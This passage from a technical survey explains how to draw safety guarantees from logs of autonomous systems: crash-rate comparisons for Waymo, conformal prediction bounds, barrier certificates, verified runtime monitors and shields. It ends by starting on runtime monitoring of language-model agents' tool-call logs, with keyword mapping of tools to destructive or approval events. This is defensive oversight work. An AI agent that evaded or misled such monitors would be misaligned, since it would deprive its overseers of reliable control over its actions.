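| Austin | 21.1 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

In Los Angeles, the true rate is very probably less than a third of the human rate. In Atlanta, it could still be higher than the human rate. The Austin result is fragile, because Waymo leaves a crash out of this category until it has the police report. One late report of a serious injury would raise the Austin bound to about 0.23, above the benchmark.

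*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) is an independent comparison by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). The researchers started from reports that several companies had filed for 2021 to 2024. They removed duplicates and incidents that weren't real crashes, then judged which of the rest an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. Only 22% of 736 crashes met this standard. Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of those, over about 50 million miles.

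IIHS calculated that Waymo's crash rate was 68% below the human rate. Its injury crash rate was 81% lower, close to Waymo's later figure of 82%. The results by city ranged from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. IIHS could calculate rates only for Waymo, because the other companies don't publish their driverless mileage.

These comparisons avoid many perception errors, since police reports and injured people provide evidence from outside the car's software. But they measure crashes, not compliance with a formula, so a fleet could come within 5 m of pedestrians often and still injure very few of them.

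### Conformal prediction

The bound for clean runs applies to yes-or-no outcomes. Conformal prediction, which Kapoor and colleagues used to set thresholds for embeddings, gives a similar bound for measured errors. It could justify a statement such as "the logged gap is at most 0.5 m too large".

Take $n$ earlier rounds with reference data. For each round $i$, let $z_i$ be the largest amount by which the logged gap exceeded the true gap at any sample. Errors from missed people count too. Sort these values so that $z_{(1)} \le \dots \le z_{(n)}$, and choose an accepted error rate $\alpha$. If the new round is exchangeable with the earlier ones, then

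$$P\big(z_{\text{new}} \le z_{(k)}\big) \ge 1 - \alpha, \qquad k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil .$$

The proof uses only symmetry. Every ordering of exchangeable rounds is equally likely, so the new error is equally likely to take any rank among the $n+1$ values. With 99 earlier rounds and $\alpha = 0.05$, $k$ is 95. The new error exceeds the 95th smallest earlier error only if it ranks between 96th and 100th, which has a probability of 5 in 100. Ties can only reduce this probability.

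If the 95th smallest error is 0.5 m, there is at least a 95% probability that the gap recorded in the next log exceeds the true gap by no more than 0.5 m throughout the round. This holds for any error distribution and any detector. But if the detector misses the nearest person in more than 5% of rounds, the bound may grow to several metres and become useless.

A 95% guarantee needs at least 19 rounds, since $k$ can't exceed $n$. With exactly 19, the bound is the largest of their errors.

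#### Separate bounds for each moment

An engineer may want different bounds at different times, because errors may be small near the base and large at a busy junction. The simplest method treats each time step separately and combines the results with a union bound. The probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities, so for 100 steps and a total error rate of 5%, each step may fail with a probability of 0.0005. Then $(n+1) \times 0.0005$ must be at least 1, so the engineer needs at least 1,999 rounds. With that minimum, the bound at each step is the largest error recorded at that step in any round.

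In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) instead divide the system's possible states into a few regions. They take each run's largest error within each region and divide the 5% among the regions. With seven regions, the union bound has seven terms instead of one for each time step.

Geng and colleagues tested this in simulation on a car that estimates its position from images and a small racing car with lidar. The target was for errors to stay within the bounds throughout 95% of runs. In 2,000 test runs per system, the share was 94.7% to 96.1% for the first car and 96.6% to 97.7% for the racing car, depending on the number of regions and how the allowed 5% failure rate was divided. They attribute the racing car's excess over the target to the union bound. They then use the error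 bounds to calculate reachable sets for the car.

### Predicting whether a formula will hold

Conformal prediction can also provide evidence about the rest of a run. Suppose a program forecasts the vehicle's movements halfway through each round, and a monitor calculates the robustness of G(gap ≥ 5) on the forecast. For 99 earlier rounds, the engineer subtracts the actual robustness, calculated at the end of the round, from the forecast robustness. If the 95th smallest overestimate is 1.6 m and today's forecast has a robustness of 2.2 m, the actual robustness will be at least 0.6 m with a probability of at least 95%, provided today's round is exchangeable with the earlier ones. The same method works for any formula with a robustness value, and the forecaster may be a neural network that nobody can analyse.

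*How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2025) studies safety forecasts for systems that steer directly from camera images. The test systems were a simulated racing car, a simulated cart that balances a pole, and a small physical car on a two-lane track. The forecasting programs use the latest images to predict whether the system will be safe a given number of frames later, for example whether the racing car will be on the track. This requirement is simpler than most temporal formulas because it covers only that later frame, so the car may leave the track and return in between.

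Yes-or-no predictions became much less reliable further ahead. The predictor with the best F1 score on the racing car classified 18% of unsafe cases as safe at 60 frames ahead and 36% at 180 frames.

Mao and colleagues therefore preferred to predict probabilities. They grouped similar predictions and used conformal prediction to bound the difference between the average predicted probability in a group and the share of cases that were safe. The average bound was 0.092 for the racing car, so a predicted probability of 90% becomes a range from about 81% to 99%. The average bound was 0.041 for the cart and 0.063 for the physical car.

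They formed the calibration groups by repeatedly sampling from one fixed set of recordings, so their formal guarantee covers only further samples from that set. Their test on separate recordings is better evidence. The bounds contained the actual differences 96.2% of the time for the racing car, 96.1% for the cart and 98.5% for the physical car, compared with a target of 95%.

### Testing the assumptions

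All these results require the new run to resemble the recorded ones in a precise sense. This assumption can fail in several ways, and each correction has a drawback.

#### Dependent runs

If the vehicle drove its 3,000 rounds over 60 days, the 50 rounds of each day shared weather, roadworks and perhaps a dirty lens, so they provide less information than 50 independent rounds. The safest correction is to treat each day as one trial. Sixty days without a violation then show with 95% confidence that at most 4.9% of days include a violation, a much weaker bound than 0.1% of rounds.

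An engineer who knew how strongly violations cluster within a day could find a value in between, but clean logs can't show this because they contain no violations. For conformal prediction, the corresponding correction is to use each day's largest error, which leaves 60 calibration values instead of 3,000.

#### Changed weather or a new city

If only the mix of conditions changes, the engineer can reweight the results. Suppose 2,700 of the clean rounds were in dry weather and 300 in rain. The violation rate is then at most 0.14% in dry weather and 1.2% in rain, with each bound at 97.5% confidence so that both hold together with 95% confidence. In a city where half of all rounds are in rain, the overall bound is 0.68%, almost seven times the original bound.

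Conformal prediction allows a similar correction by giving more weight to calibration runs that are typical of the new place. The engineer has to know the right weights, and a few heavily weighted runs may determine the result. Waymo uses the same idea when it weights human crash rates by area. This weighting can't adjust for time of day because the traffic volumes are annual averages.

Weighting the logged runs can't account for conditions that never occurred in them. Waymo notes that its current cities have little or no snowfall, so its crash rates don't show how its cars would perform in snow.

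If the engineer can only put an upper bound on the total change in conditions, they can add a safety margin to cover it. Suppose the probability of any event differs by at most 3 percentage points between the old and new conditions. Calibrating for 98% under the old conditions then guarantees 95% under the new ones. This requires at least 49 runs instead of 19, and evidence for the 3-point bound from somewhere other than the old logs.

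In experiments by Mao and colleagues, a safety classifier labeled 0.4% of unsafe scenes as safe on normal images of the racing car, but 53% on distorted images produced by their forecasting software. They then adapted the classifier to each new image by making its outputs agree across several altered copies, which requires no new labels. The error rate on the distorted images fell to 7%, but the F1 score on normal images also fell, from 99.6% to 97.1%. For the cart, the adapted classifier still labeled 17% of unsafe distorted scenes as safe, and the procedure provides no guarantee.

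Whether conformal prediction bounds hold depends on how much conditions differ between calibration and use. Geng and colleagues blurred the camera images for one of their cars, although its neural network had been trained on sharp ones. The bounds still held because the calibration runs had the same blur as the test runs.

#### Updated software

After an update, the old logs describe a different system. The strict correction is to start counting again, which requires another 3,000 rounds. This can be impossible for rare events, because if a manufacturer updates its software every 10 million miles, no version reaches 275 million. Ten million miles without a death would only show that the death rate is below 30 per 100 million miles, a limit about 27 times the human rate.

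An update to the perception software is easier to evaluate because engineers can run the new detector on stored camera images and calculate a new error bound without driving. However, if the new version causes the vehicle to pass closer to people, the camera will record different images, and the bound may no longer apply.

Adding miles driven before an update to those driven after it is valid only if the update made nothing worse. That may be plausible after a small correction, but it still needs evidence.

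#### Selected or repeatedly inspected logs

Suppose the vehicle drove 3,100 rounds and 100 of them left no usable log. If collisions tend to destroy the recorder, the other 3,000 aren't a fair sample. Counting every missing log as a violation is safe, but it treats 3.2% of the rounds as failures.

Choosing logs by their content can make an error bound unreliable for the chosen logs. A 95% bound allows the error to exceed it in about 50 of 1,000 rounds. If an investigator looks only at the 100 logs in which the vehicle appears to have just kept its distance, all 50 could be among them, because overstating the gap can make a violation look like a narrow pass. The investigator can correct for this by calibrating the bound on earlier rounds chosen by the same rule, but this leaves far fewer rounds for calibration.

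Restarting the count after each violation also invalidates the result. If the true violation rate is 0.2%, a series of 3,000 rounds has only about a 1 in 400 chance of containing no violations, but an operator who keeps restarting will eventually get such a series.

Inspecting a clean record every day, however, requires no correction if the starting date was fixed in advance. The reported bound falls below the true violation rate only if the record has stayed clean for so long that, at that rate, fewer than 5% of records would have done so. After the first violation, repeated inspections do require a correction. With one violation in 3,000 rounds, dividing the 5% error probability among twelve monthly inspections raises the bound from 0.16% to about 0.25%.

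Checking several formulas on the same logs weakens the bound for each one. Suppose $n$ runs show no violations of 20 formulas. To keep 95% confidence in all 20 bounds together, each can have only a twentieth of the 5% chance of error, which doubles the upper bound on each formula's violation probability from $3/n$ to about $6/n$. If engineers choose a formula or threshold after looking at the logs, they should test it on different logs. Geng and colleagues, for example, used 500 runs to choose the regions for the image-based car and another 1,500 to calculate the bounds.

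Waymo updates both its published fleet data and its methods over time, according to its release notes (Waymo, 2025). It keeps earlier versions available for download, so outsiders can check whether a change in the results comes from the driving or from the method.

#### Reactions of other road users

People may change their behaviour in response to the vehicle. Pedestrians who learn that delivery vehicles always stop may step out in front of them more often. Logs from the first weeks, when the vehicles were unfamiliar, contain few such encounters. An operator can expand the fleet in stages and recalibrate the bounds after each one, but this delays deployment, and every stage still begins with the bounds from the previous stage.

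Another method adjusts the error rate after every round. Let $e_t$ be 1 if the error in round $t$ exceeded its bound and 0 otherwise. The next round uses

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(0.05 - e_t),$$

where $\gamma$ sets the speed of adjustment. Each failure lowers $\alpha$ and so widens the next bound. The long-run share of failures then approaches 5% even if people's behaviour keeps changing. With $\gamma = 0.01$ and a starting value of 5%, this share is within about 10 percentage points of the target after 1,000 rounds and within 1 point after 10,000. The method needs the true gaps soon after each round and may sometimes have to return an infinite bound. It also guarantees nothing about any particular round.

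### Average guarantees and particular situations

Even when the assumptions hold, a 95% guarantee is an average over all rounds, so coverage can be much lower in some conditions. If 90% of rounds take place by day and the bound holds for 99% of those, it could hold for only 59% of the rounds at night, since $0.9 \times 0.99 + 0.1 \times 0.59 = 0.95$.

It is also an average over the calibration data the engineer might have collected. With 99 independent rounds, there is about a 1 in 40 chance that the bound will hold for fewer than 90% of future rounds. An engineer who wants 95% confidence that the bound covers at least 95% of future rounds can use the largest error from 59 independent rounds instead of 19. The formula for clean runs gives 59, because $0.95^{59}$ is just below 0.05.

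Calibrating separately for each group, such as rounds at night, gives a guarantee for each one. The engineer has to define the groups in advance and needs at least 19 night rounds to calibrate that group. The regions used by Geng and colleagues achieve this only partly. Their guarantee for a region is that if a run enters it, the error there stays within the bound, and a run that never enters satisfies this automatically. For a region that few runs visit, the guarantee could therefore hold even if the errors inside it were usually too large.

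Sorting runs by two kinds of light, three of weather and five of road gives 30 groups, which need at least 570 runs if the runs are spread evenly. Each further detail multiplies both numbers. A situation described in full, down to the person, their coat and the street corner, has never occurred before, so there are no earlier runs from which to calculate its error rate.

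## Proofs that combine logs with a model of the system

A model describes how a system gets from any state to the next, so it can support conclusions about situations that no log contains. If the model describes the real system correctly, it can rule out the program $S'$ from the previous section, which fits all 3,000 logs. The engineers then need the logs only for the numbers they don't know.

### A proof from two logged transitions

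Suppose the delivery vehicle follows a line along the pavement and corrects its steering once a second. Let $x$ be its distance from the line in decimetres, positive to the left and negative to the right. The engineers know that the next value, $x^+$, is

$$x^+ = a\,x + w, \qquad |w| \le 0.1,$$

where $a$ is an unknown constant and $w$ is a disturbance, such as a gust of wind, that can differ from step to step. The log contains two transitions, from 2 to 1.7 and from 4 to 3.3. The vehicle must stay within 4 dm of the line.

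The first transition gives $1.7 = 2a + w$, so $2a$ lies between 1.6 and 1.8, and $a$ between 0.8 and 0.9. The second gives $3.3 = 4a + w$, so $4a$ lies between 3.2 and 3.4, and $a$ between 0.8 and 0.85. Both bounds on $a$ must hold, so $a$ is in [0.8, 0.85].

If the vehicle is within 4 dm of the line at one step, then at the next step

$$|x^+| \le 0.85 \cdot 4 + 0.1 = 3.5.$$

It is therefore still within 4 dm, and the same argument applies to every later step. This proves the requirement from two log entries for every run that starts within 4 dm of the line, including runs that start to the right of the line, where the log has no entries.

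### When the noise bound or the linearity fails

The proof depends on the noise bound of 0.1. If disturbances can actually reach 0.5, the log also fits $a = 0.95$, with disturbances of −0.2 and −0.5. With that value of $a$, a disturbance of +0.5 would take the vehicle from 4 dm to 4.3 dm.

For any noise bound $W$, the second transition limits $a$ to at most $(3.3 + W)/4$, so the next distance is at most $3.3 + 2W$. The proof therefore works for noise of up to 0.35. The log can't show that the noise stays below this limit, because a larger disturbance may not have occurred yet. It can only show that a bound is too small. Here it rules out any bound below 0.033, because no value of $a$ would then fit both transitions.

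Linearity is the other assumption. Suppose the vehicle really moves according to

$$x^+ = 0.83\,x - x(x-2)(x-4) + w.$$

The extra term is zero at 2 and 4 dm, so this system also fits the log, with disturbances of 0.04 and −0.02. But from 3 dm, it moves to about 5.5 dm. A single log entry at 3 dm would reveal this, but further entries at 2 and 4 dm would not, however many there were.

A weaker assumption than linearity can be enough. For a system $x^+ = f(x) + w$, we can assume only that $f$ changes by at most $L$ times the change in $x$, where $L$ is called a Lipschitz constant. With $L = 1$, the first transition shows that $f(2)$ is between 1.6 and 1.8. For any $x$ between 0 and 4, $f(x)$ can differ from $f(2)$ by at most 2, so it lies between −0.4 and 3.8. With noise, the next position is at most 3.9, which is within the limit.

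To the right of the line, the two logged transitions no longer suffice, because they allow $f(-4)$ to be as low as −4.4. The engineers need another transition there, such as one from −2 to −1.7. The weaker the assumption about the system, the more of its states the log has to cover.

### Reachable sets from noisy data

Alanwar, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis from Noisy Data*, extend the first calculation to systems with several variables and control inputs. Their linear system is $x(k+1) = A\,x(k) + B\,u(k) + w(k)$, where $u$ is the input, such as a steering command, and $A$ and $B$ are unknown matrices. The models that fit the log form the set

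$$\mathcal{N} = \{[A\;\,B] \mid X_+ = A X_- + B U_- + W_-,\; W_- \in \mathcal{M}_w\}.$$

Here $X_-$ contains the logged states, $X_+$ the states that followed them, and $U_-$ the inputs. The set $\mathcal{M}_w$ contains every noise sequence within the assumed bound. In the steering example, $\mathcal{N}$ is the interval [0.8, 0.85].

To find the states the system can reach, a program starts from the set of possible initial states. At each step, it applies every model in $\mathcal{N}$ to every state in the current set and every allowed input, then adds every possible noise value. The true matrices belong to $\mathcal{N}$ by assumption, so the reachable sets contain every state the real system can enter. A single best-fitting model wouldn't guarantee this. In the steering example, least squares gives $a = 0.83$, but the true value could be 0.85.

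Handling the exact set of models takes a lot of computation when there are many variables, so Alanwar and colleagues enclose it in a simpler but less precise shape called a matrix zonotope. For the two logged transitions, an enclosure based on least squares gives [0.80, 0.86], which raises the bound on the next distance from 3.5 to 3.54. They also introduce constrained matrix zonotopes, which are tighter but take longer to compute. Engineers can narrow the set further with what they already know, for example that one variable has no effect on another.

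Alanwar and colleagues also handle logs with measurement errors. If each logged distance in the example may be wrong by up to 0.1 dm, the second transition allows $a$ to be as large as 3.5/3.9 (about 0.90). The next distance is then at most 3.7 dm, so the proof still works. It fails once the errors can exceed about 0.25 dm.

Other versions of the method cover polynomial systems and nonlinear systems with a Lipschitz constant. In each case, the theorem covers every run of the real system from the initial set, for as many steps as the program computes. It holds if the system belongs to the assumed class and the noise stays within the bound. The researchers applied their algorithms to numerical examples and real experiments. If a state recorded in a real experiment falls outside the reachable sets, at least one of these conditions is false.

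### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate can prove safety without computing one reachable set after another. It is a function $V$ that assigns a number to each state, chosen so that no run can climb from the values at the start to those in the unsafe region. Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2025), in *Data-Driven Neural Certificate Synthesis*, use these conditions for runs of $T$ steps:

$$\begin{aligned}
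V(x) &\le 0 \quad \text{for every initial state } x \in X_I \\
V(x) &> 0 \quad \text{for every unsafe state } x \in X_U \\
V(x(k+1)) - V(x(k)) &< \frac{1}{T}\Big(\inf_{X_U} V - \sup_{X_I} V\Big) \quad \text{at every step.}
\end{aligned}$$

$V$ may rise during a run, but $T$ such rises total less than the difference between its highest initial value and its lowest unsafe value.

Suppose the vehicle starts within 1 dm of the line, and 4 dm or more is unsafe. Take $V(x) = |x| - 1$, which is at most 0 at the start and at least 3 in the unsafe region. Under the linear model, $|x|$ can rise by at most 0.1 in one step. For runs of 20 steps, the permitted rise per step is 3/20 = 0.15, so $V$ is a valid certificate. For runs of 40 steps, the permitted rise is 3/40 = 0.075, so $V$ fails, although the vehicle is just as safe. The function $\max(|x|, 1) - 1$ works for any number of steps because it never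 rises. Failing to find a certificate is therefore not evidence that the vehicle is unsafe.

The first two conditions concern only $V$ and the chosen sets. To check the third, engineers need a model of the system or data from it.

#### Covering the state space with samples

One approach is to observe a single step from many states and check the third condition at each. If the condition holds at a sampled state with some margin, a Lipschitz constant gives the distance from that state within which it must still hold. With a margin of 0.05 and a constant of 1, each sample covers 0.05 dm on either side, so 80 evenly spaced samples cover the range from −4 to 4 dm.

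A vehicle's state usually includes other variables, such as speed and heading. If each needs 80 values, two variables require 6,400 samples and four require about 41 million. *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025) studies how to use fewer samples, but the number required still grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Systems with random behaviour need even more data. The method in *Data-driven verification and synthesis of stochastic systems via barrier certificates* (2021) collects many successors of each sampled state to estimate an average.

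The Lipschitz constant is another difficulty. *Data-driven Safety Verification of Stochastic Systems via Barrier Certificates* (2021) calculates how many samples engineers need for a confidence level they choose in advance, but the calculation requires this constant. Engineers can estimate it from the differences between pairs of samples, but this gives only a lower bound, because the steepest change may lie between samples. For the nonlinear steering system above, the two logged transitions give an estimate of 0.8, while the magnitude of the real slope reaches about 7 between 0 and 4 dm.

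*Data-driven verification and synthesis of stochastic systems via barrier certificates* fits a probability distribution to the sampled slopes and extrapolates from it. This may give a good estimate, but the safety proof then depends on the fit. The paper also derives a formula for quadratic certificates, $V(x) = x^\top P x$, but it is partly circular because the bound on the Lipschitz constant depends on the size of $P$, and calculating $P$ requires the bound.

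If the constant is correct and there are enough samples, the certificate covers every initial state, including rare ones, at the confidence level stated for the method's random samples.

#### Certificates for a new run

Rickard and colleagues avoid both the Lipschitz constant and the exponential growth by proving a weaker claim. They record complete runs from randomly chosen initial states and train a neural network to serve as $V$. They then bound the probability that a new run from the same distribution violates the certificate's conditions, which guarantee safety on any run where they hold.

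The bound depends on the size of the compression set, a smaller set of runs that would have produced the same certificate. If a few runs determine $V$, the remaining runs serve as a test that $V$ has passed. The researchers learn the size of this set only after training, so they can't state the bound in advance.

Like the bound of $3/n$ for $n$ runs without a violation, this guarantee concerns a new run from the same distribution. An operator who needs only such a guarantee can get it by counting runs without a violation, without using the neural network. A certificate also shows how the system avoids the unsafe region, and Rickard and colleagues regard their method as a first step towards designing controllers with such certificates.

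### Checking logged steps against a verified model

Engineers can also start with a physics-based model and prove it safe before they have any logs. *The Logical Path to Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) describes this approach. KeYmaera X is a theorem prover for models that combine a program's decisions with continuous motion.

Suppose the delivery vehicle approaches a person who is standing still, and the gap must stay at 5 m or more. Every 0.1 s, the controller chooses between accelerating at up to 2 m/s² and braking at 4 m/s². In Platzer's notation, the model has the form

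$$\alpha = \big(\big((?C;\, \text{accelerate}) \cup \text{brake}\big);\, \text{motion}\big)^*.$$

The symbol $\cup$ stands for a free choice and $^*$ for any number of repetitions. The test $?C$ allows acceleration only if condition $C$ holds. For this vehicle, $C$ has to ensure that it could still stop in time after accelerating for 0.1 s from its current speed $v$:

$$\text{gap} \ge 5 + 0.1\,v + 0.01 + \frac{(v + 0.2)^2}{8}.$$

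At 6 m/s, the vehicle needs a gap of about 10.4 m before it may do anything other than brake. With a gap of 10 m, it may only brake, and it stops 5.5 m from the person. Engineers don't have to know every such condition beforehand, because a proof attempt fails until they add the ones it needs.

The theorem has the form $\varphi \rightarrow [\alpha]\psi$, which means that if the initial state satisfies $\varphi$, then $\psi$ holds after every run of the model $\alpha$. Here $\varphi$ requires enough room to stop and $\psi$ is gap ≥ 5. The proof covers any controller that respects $C$, even an unpredictable neural network. The proof is also unlikely to contain a mistake, because the part of KeYmaera X that has to be correct is less than 2,000 lines long and researchers have checked the underlying logic in two other proof assistants.

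*Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) states that such a theorem, which is about a mathematical model, implies the safety of the real system only as far as the model is adequate. ModelPlex addresses this limitation by deriving a monitor from the verified model. For each pair of successive recorded states, the monitor checks whether the model could have moved from the first to the second. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) expresses this check as a formula of the form $\langle\alpha\rangle(x^+ = x)$, which means that at least one run of $\alpha$ ends in the recorded next state.

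For the steering model, this check allows a vehicle at 3 dm to move to any distance between 2.3 and 2.65 dm. If the log shows 2.9 dm instead, the vehicle has made a move that the model doesn't allow. It is still within the required 4 dm, but the proof that it will stay there no longer applies.

If the initial state satisfies $\varphi$ and every logged step passes, the recorded run was safe. The system stays safe for as long as it keeps following the model, but no log can prove that it will. Suppose wet leaves reduce the delivery vehicle's braking to 3 m/s². From 6 m/s, its speed after 0.1 s is 5.7 m/s instead of 5.6, and the monitor reports a deviation. But the vehicle now needs 6 m to stop, so with an initial gap of 10 m it stops 4 m from the person. A live monitor can block an unsafe command before the vehicle carries it out, but it can detect weak braking only after braking starts.

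Engineers who are unsure which of several models is correct can permit only actions that are safe under every remaining model, and discard models as observations contradict them. The safety guarantee still holds if one of the models is correct. For cases where none is, Platzer reports experiments in which a learning system used a numerical measure of compliance to help it return to modelled behaviour. He distinguishes this observed recovery from a proof of safety.

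These guarantees also require bounded sensor errors. Platzer considers justifying such bounds the real challenge that remains, particularly for learned perception.

### Error bounds for learned perception

Geng and colleagues obtain the missing bounds from recorded runs and insert them into a model of everything else. Their system is

$$x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k), \qquad y_k = g(x_k) + v_k, \qquad u_k = h(y_k).$$

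The engineers know the motion model $f$ and the controller $h$. The perception software should report $g(x_k)$, such as the car's position, but its output $y_k$ contains an unknown error $v_k$. Only this error needs a bound, so the engineers don't need a mathematical model of the camera or the neural network. Conformal prediction gives a separate bound for each region of the state space.

The steering example shows why it helps to bound the perception error separately in each region. Suppose the vehicle steers by its estimated distance $y$, so that $x^+ = x - 0.2\,y + w$. With a perception error of at most $\eta$, the next distance is at most $0.8\,|x| + 0.2\,\eta + 0.1$. Let the error be at most 0.5 dm within 2 dm of the line and at most 3 dm further out. A vehicle that starts within 2 dm of the line then stays within 1.8 dm of it from the next step on. With the 3 dm bound everywhere, the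 engineers could only show that it stays within 3.5 dm.

Geng and colleagues choose bounds on the perception errors that all hold throughout at least 95% of runs, then calculate the reachable sets as if the bounds always held. The car can leave these sets only if an earlier perception error exceeded its bound, which happens in at most 5% of runs. The car therefore stays inside the sets for the whole run with a probability of at least 95%.

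The calculation can become very slow because the program has to follow both possibilities when a reachable set extends over two regions or the controller could give either of two commands. The number of branches can grow exponentially, so Geng and colleagues cap it. Above the cap, the program groups branches whose centres are close together and replaces each group with one set that encloses them all. This never omits a reachable state, but it may add states that the car can't reach.

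One test used Mountain Car, a simulation in which a car with a weak engine has to gain momentum on one hill before it can climb another. One neural network estimated the car's position from images and a second set the throttle. With the state space divided into seven regions, the widths of the reachable sets over 90 steps added up to 4.36, compared with 5.51 for the best version of an earlier method whose bounds vary over time rather than by region. But the calculation took 256 hours instead of 48. With only two regions, the total was at least 9.5, which is worse than the earlier method.

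The other test used a one-tenth-scale racing car taking a corner, with a controller that always steers fully left or fully right. The table shows the effect of the branch limit for one choice of nine regions.

| Maximum number of branches | Computing time (hours) | Verified distance from the walls (cm) | Total area of the reachable sets (m²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 49 | 9.0 | 3.89 |
| 50 | 74 | 19.9 | 3.06 |
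| 100 | 109 | 21.0 | 2.61 |
| 300 | 213 | 21.0 | 2.46 |
| 500 | 336 | 21.0 | 2.45 |

More than 100 branches made the sets smaller but didn't improve the verified distance. The car comes closest to a wall just after the corner, and most of the branches appear later. The earlier method verified at most 20.0 cm and took about as long, so the regions made less difference here than for Mountain Car.

The result for the racing car covers 50 steps, or five seconds, of a new run with the same controller and the same distributions of initial states and perception errors. It assumes that the equations of motion are exact, but they leave out tyre slip. The 5% allowance doesn't cover a skid either, because it comes only from perception errors.

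### Interval Markov decision processes

In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) model how often perception makes each error instead of bounding the size of the errors. They divide the state space into tiles and record, for each tile, how often the perception software places the system in each possible tile. If 10 of 200 estimates made in one tile place the system in the same wrong tile, a 95% confidence interval for the probability of that error is 2.4% to 9.0%.

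The known controller and dynamics then determine which tiles the system can enter next. The result is an interval Markov decision process, a model in which each transition has a range of possible probabilities and some choices remain open. A model checker finds the lowest probability of meeting the requirement over all permitted probabilities and choices.

The guarantee contains two probabilities:

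$$\Pr_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\Pr_{\tau}(\tau \models \varphi) \ge 1 - \beta\Big] \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

The inner statement is that at least a share $1-\beta$ of the system's runs $\tau$ satisfy the requirement $\varphi$. The outer statement is that if researchers repeatedly collected a new dataset $\mathcal{D}$ and built a new model from it, the inner statement would be true in at least a share $1-\alpha$ of cases.

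The theorem requires the model to include the real system's behaviour with confidence $1-\alpha$, and the published algorithms don't fully ensure this. They divide $\alpha$ among the possible estimates within a tile, but not among the tiles, so the confidence that all the intervals are correct may be below $1-\alpha$. They calculate no interval for an error that never occurred in the data, although an error absent from 200 samples could still have a probability of about 1.5%. They also calculate the next tiles only from the corners of the current one, so they could miss a controller that behaves differently in the middle. In the tests, the model still covered all the recorded behaviour.

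In one simulated task, an agent had to reach a waypoint within 100 steps without hitting a barrier. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the verified probability of success ranged from 69% at the furthest starting point to 84% at a nearer one. In separate validation runs under normal conditions, the agent always succeeded. A coarse model can lower the verified probability. In another test, halving the width of the model's tiles raised it from 3.6% to 99.98% for the same system.

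For Mountain Car, the researchers reported a success probability of 99.91% from two starting states. In both, the car was already close to the goal and near its maximum speed, so this result doesn't cover the harder part of the task.

#### Moving to a new environment

Different lighting or a different camera can change the error probabilities. Peper and colleagues therefore collect new runs and check whether the old intervals still apply. For each tile, they start with a uniform prior over the possible error probabilities and update it with the new counts. They then calculate the posterior probability that the true error probabilities lie within the old intervals. If the true error probabilities lie within these intervals for every tile, the old safety bound also holds in the new environment.

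The outer probability, written $1-\gamma$, is now a degree of belief based on one dataset and a prior, rather than the success rate of a repeated procedure.

In their experiments, Peper and colleagues report the median of this probability over all tiles, because tiles with little data would make the minimum very low. But the median can be high even if agreement is poor in almost half of the tiles, and the car may have to drive through those. Even the minimum would overstate confidence in the safety bound, which requires all the intervals to hold at once. If the probability were 99% for each of 576 tiles and the beliefs were independent, the joint probability would be 0.3%.

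The median is still useful for detecting a change. It was between 0.65 and 0.78 in four tests without a change and 0.0000 in ten environments with a large change. The researchers excluded smaller changes because they couldn't determine whether those environments still fitted the model.

### Shields for uncertain perception

A shield blocks unsafe actions while the system is running. In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) build one for an aircraft that follows the centre line of a taxiway. They first assume perfect perception. For each state and action, a model checker calculates the probability of failure within the next few steps if the aircraft takes that action and then acts as safely as possible. The shield allows the action if this probability is at most $\lambda$.

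Conformal prediction then replaces the perception network's single estimate with a set of possible states. The shield allows an action only if it would be allowed in every state in the set. For example, if the set contains "slightly left of the line" and "far left of the line", and steering further left is acceptable only in the first, the shield blocks it.

Scarbro and colleagues prove that, with perfect perception, the probability of a failure within $n'$ steps is at most $1 - (1-\lambda)^{n'}$, provided that the aircraft starts in a safe state and the shield always allows at least one action. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the strictest value in their experiments, the bound rises from 41% after five steps to 96% after 30. Keeping it below 5% for 30 steps would require a $\lambda$ of about 0.0017.

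No such theorem exists yet for imperfect perception. The conformal guarantee applies to images from the same distribution as the calibration images, which came from a simulated robot placed at random on a taxiway. An aircraft that obeys the shield will visit some positions more often than others, so its images may follow a different distribution. Scarbro and colleagues suggest collecting new images with the shield switched on and repeating the calibration, but leave open whether this would establish the guarantee.

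They therefore evaluated the shield with a model checker, using error rates measured on test images. The conformal shield generally reduced the probability of failure compared with a shield that trusts the network's single estimate. But when the sets were large enough to contain the true state with 99% or 99.5% probability, the aircraft often got stuck. At 95% this was much rarer, and the aircraft completed its run more often than with the simpler shield. The 95% rate applies to each image, though, so over 30 images, an average of 1.5 sets would not contain the aircraft's true position.

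## Tool-call logs of language-model agents

The proofs in the previous section need a model of how a system gets from one state to the next, and nobody has a reliable one for a language-model agent. But the agent's log avoids one of the delivery vehicle's main problems, because a tool call is text that one program passes to another, and the log can store it exactly without relying on a camera or detector. The hard part is working out what each call means and what the log leaves out.

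### From tool calls to typed events

Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, record each step of an agent as

$$c_i = (n_i, a_i, r_i, i),$$

where $n_i$ is the name of the tool, $a_i$ its arguments, $r_i$ the result it returned and $i$ the position in the log. Many logs also contain the messages between the user and the agent.

Safety rules usually concern kinds of action, such as deleting or paying, while the log contains the names of particular tools. A program therefore has to map each call to a typed event. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) does this with keywords. A tool whose name contains "delete", "cancel" or "purge" produces a destructive event, and one whose name contains "confirm" or "approve" produces an approval. Tools that only read data produce no event.

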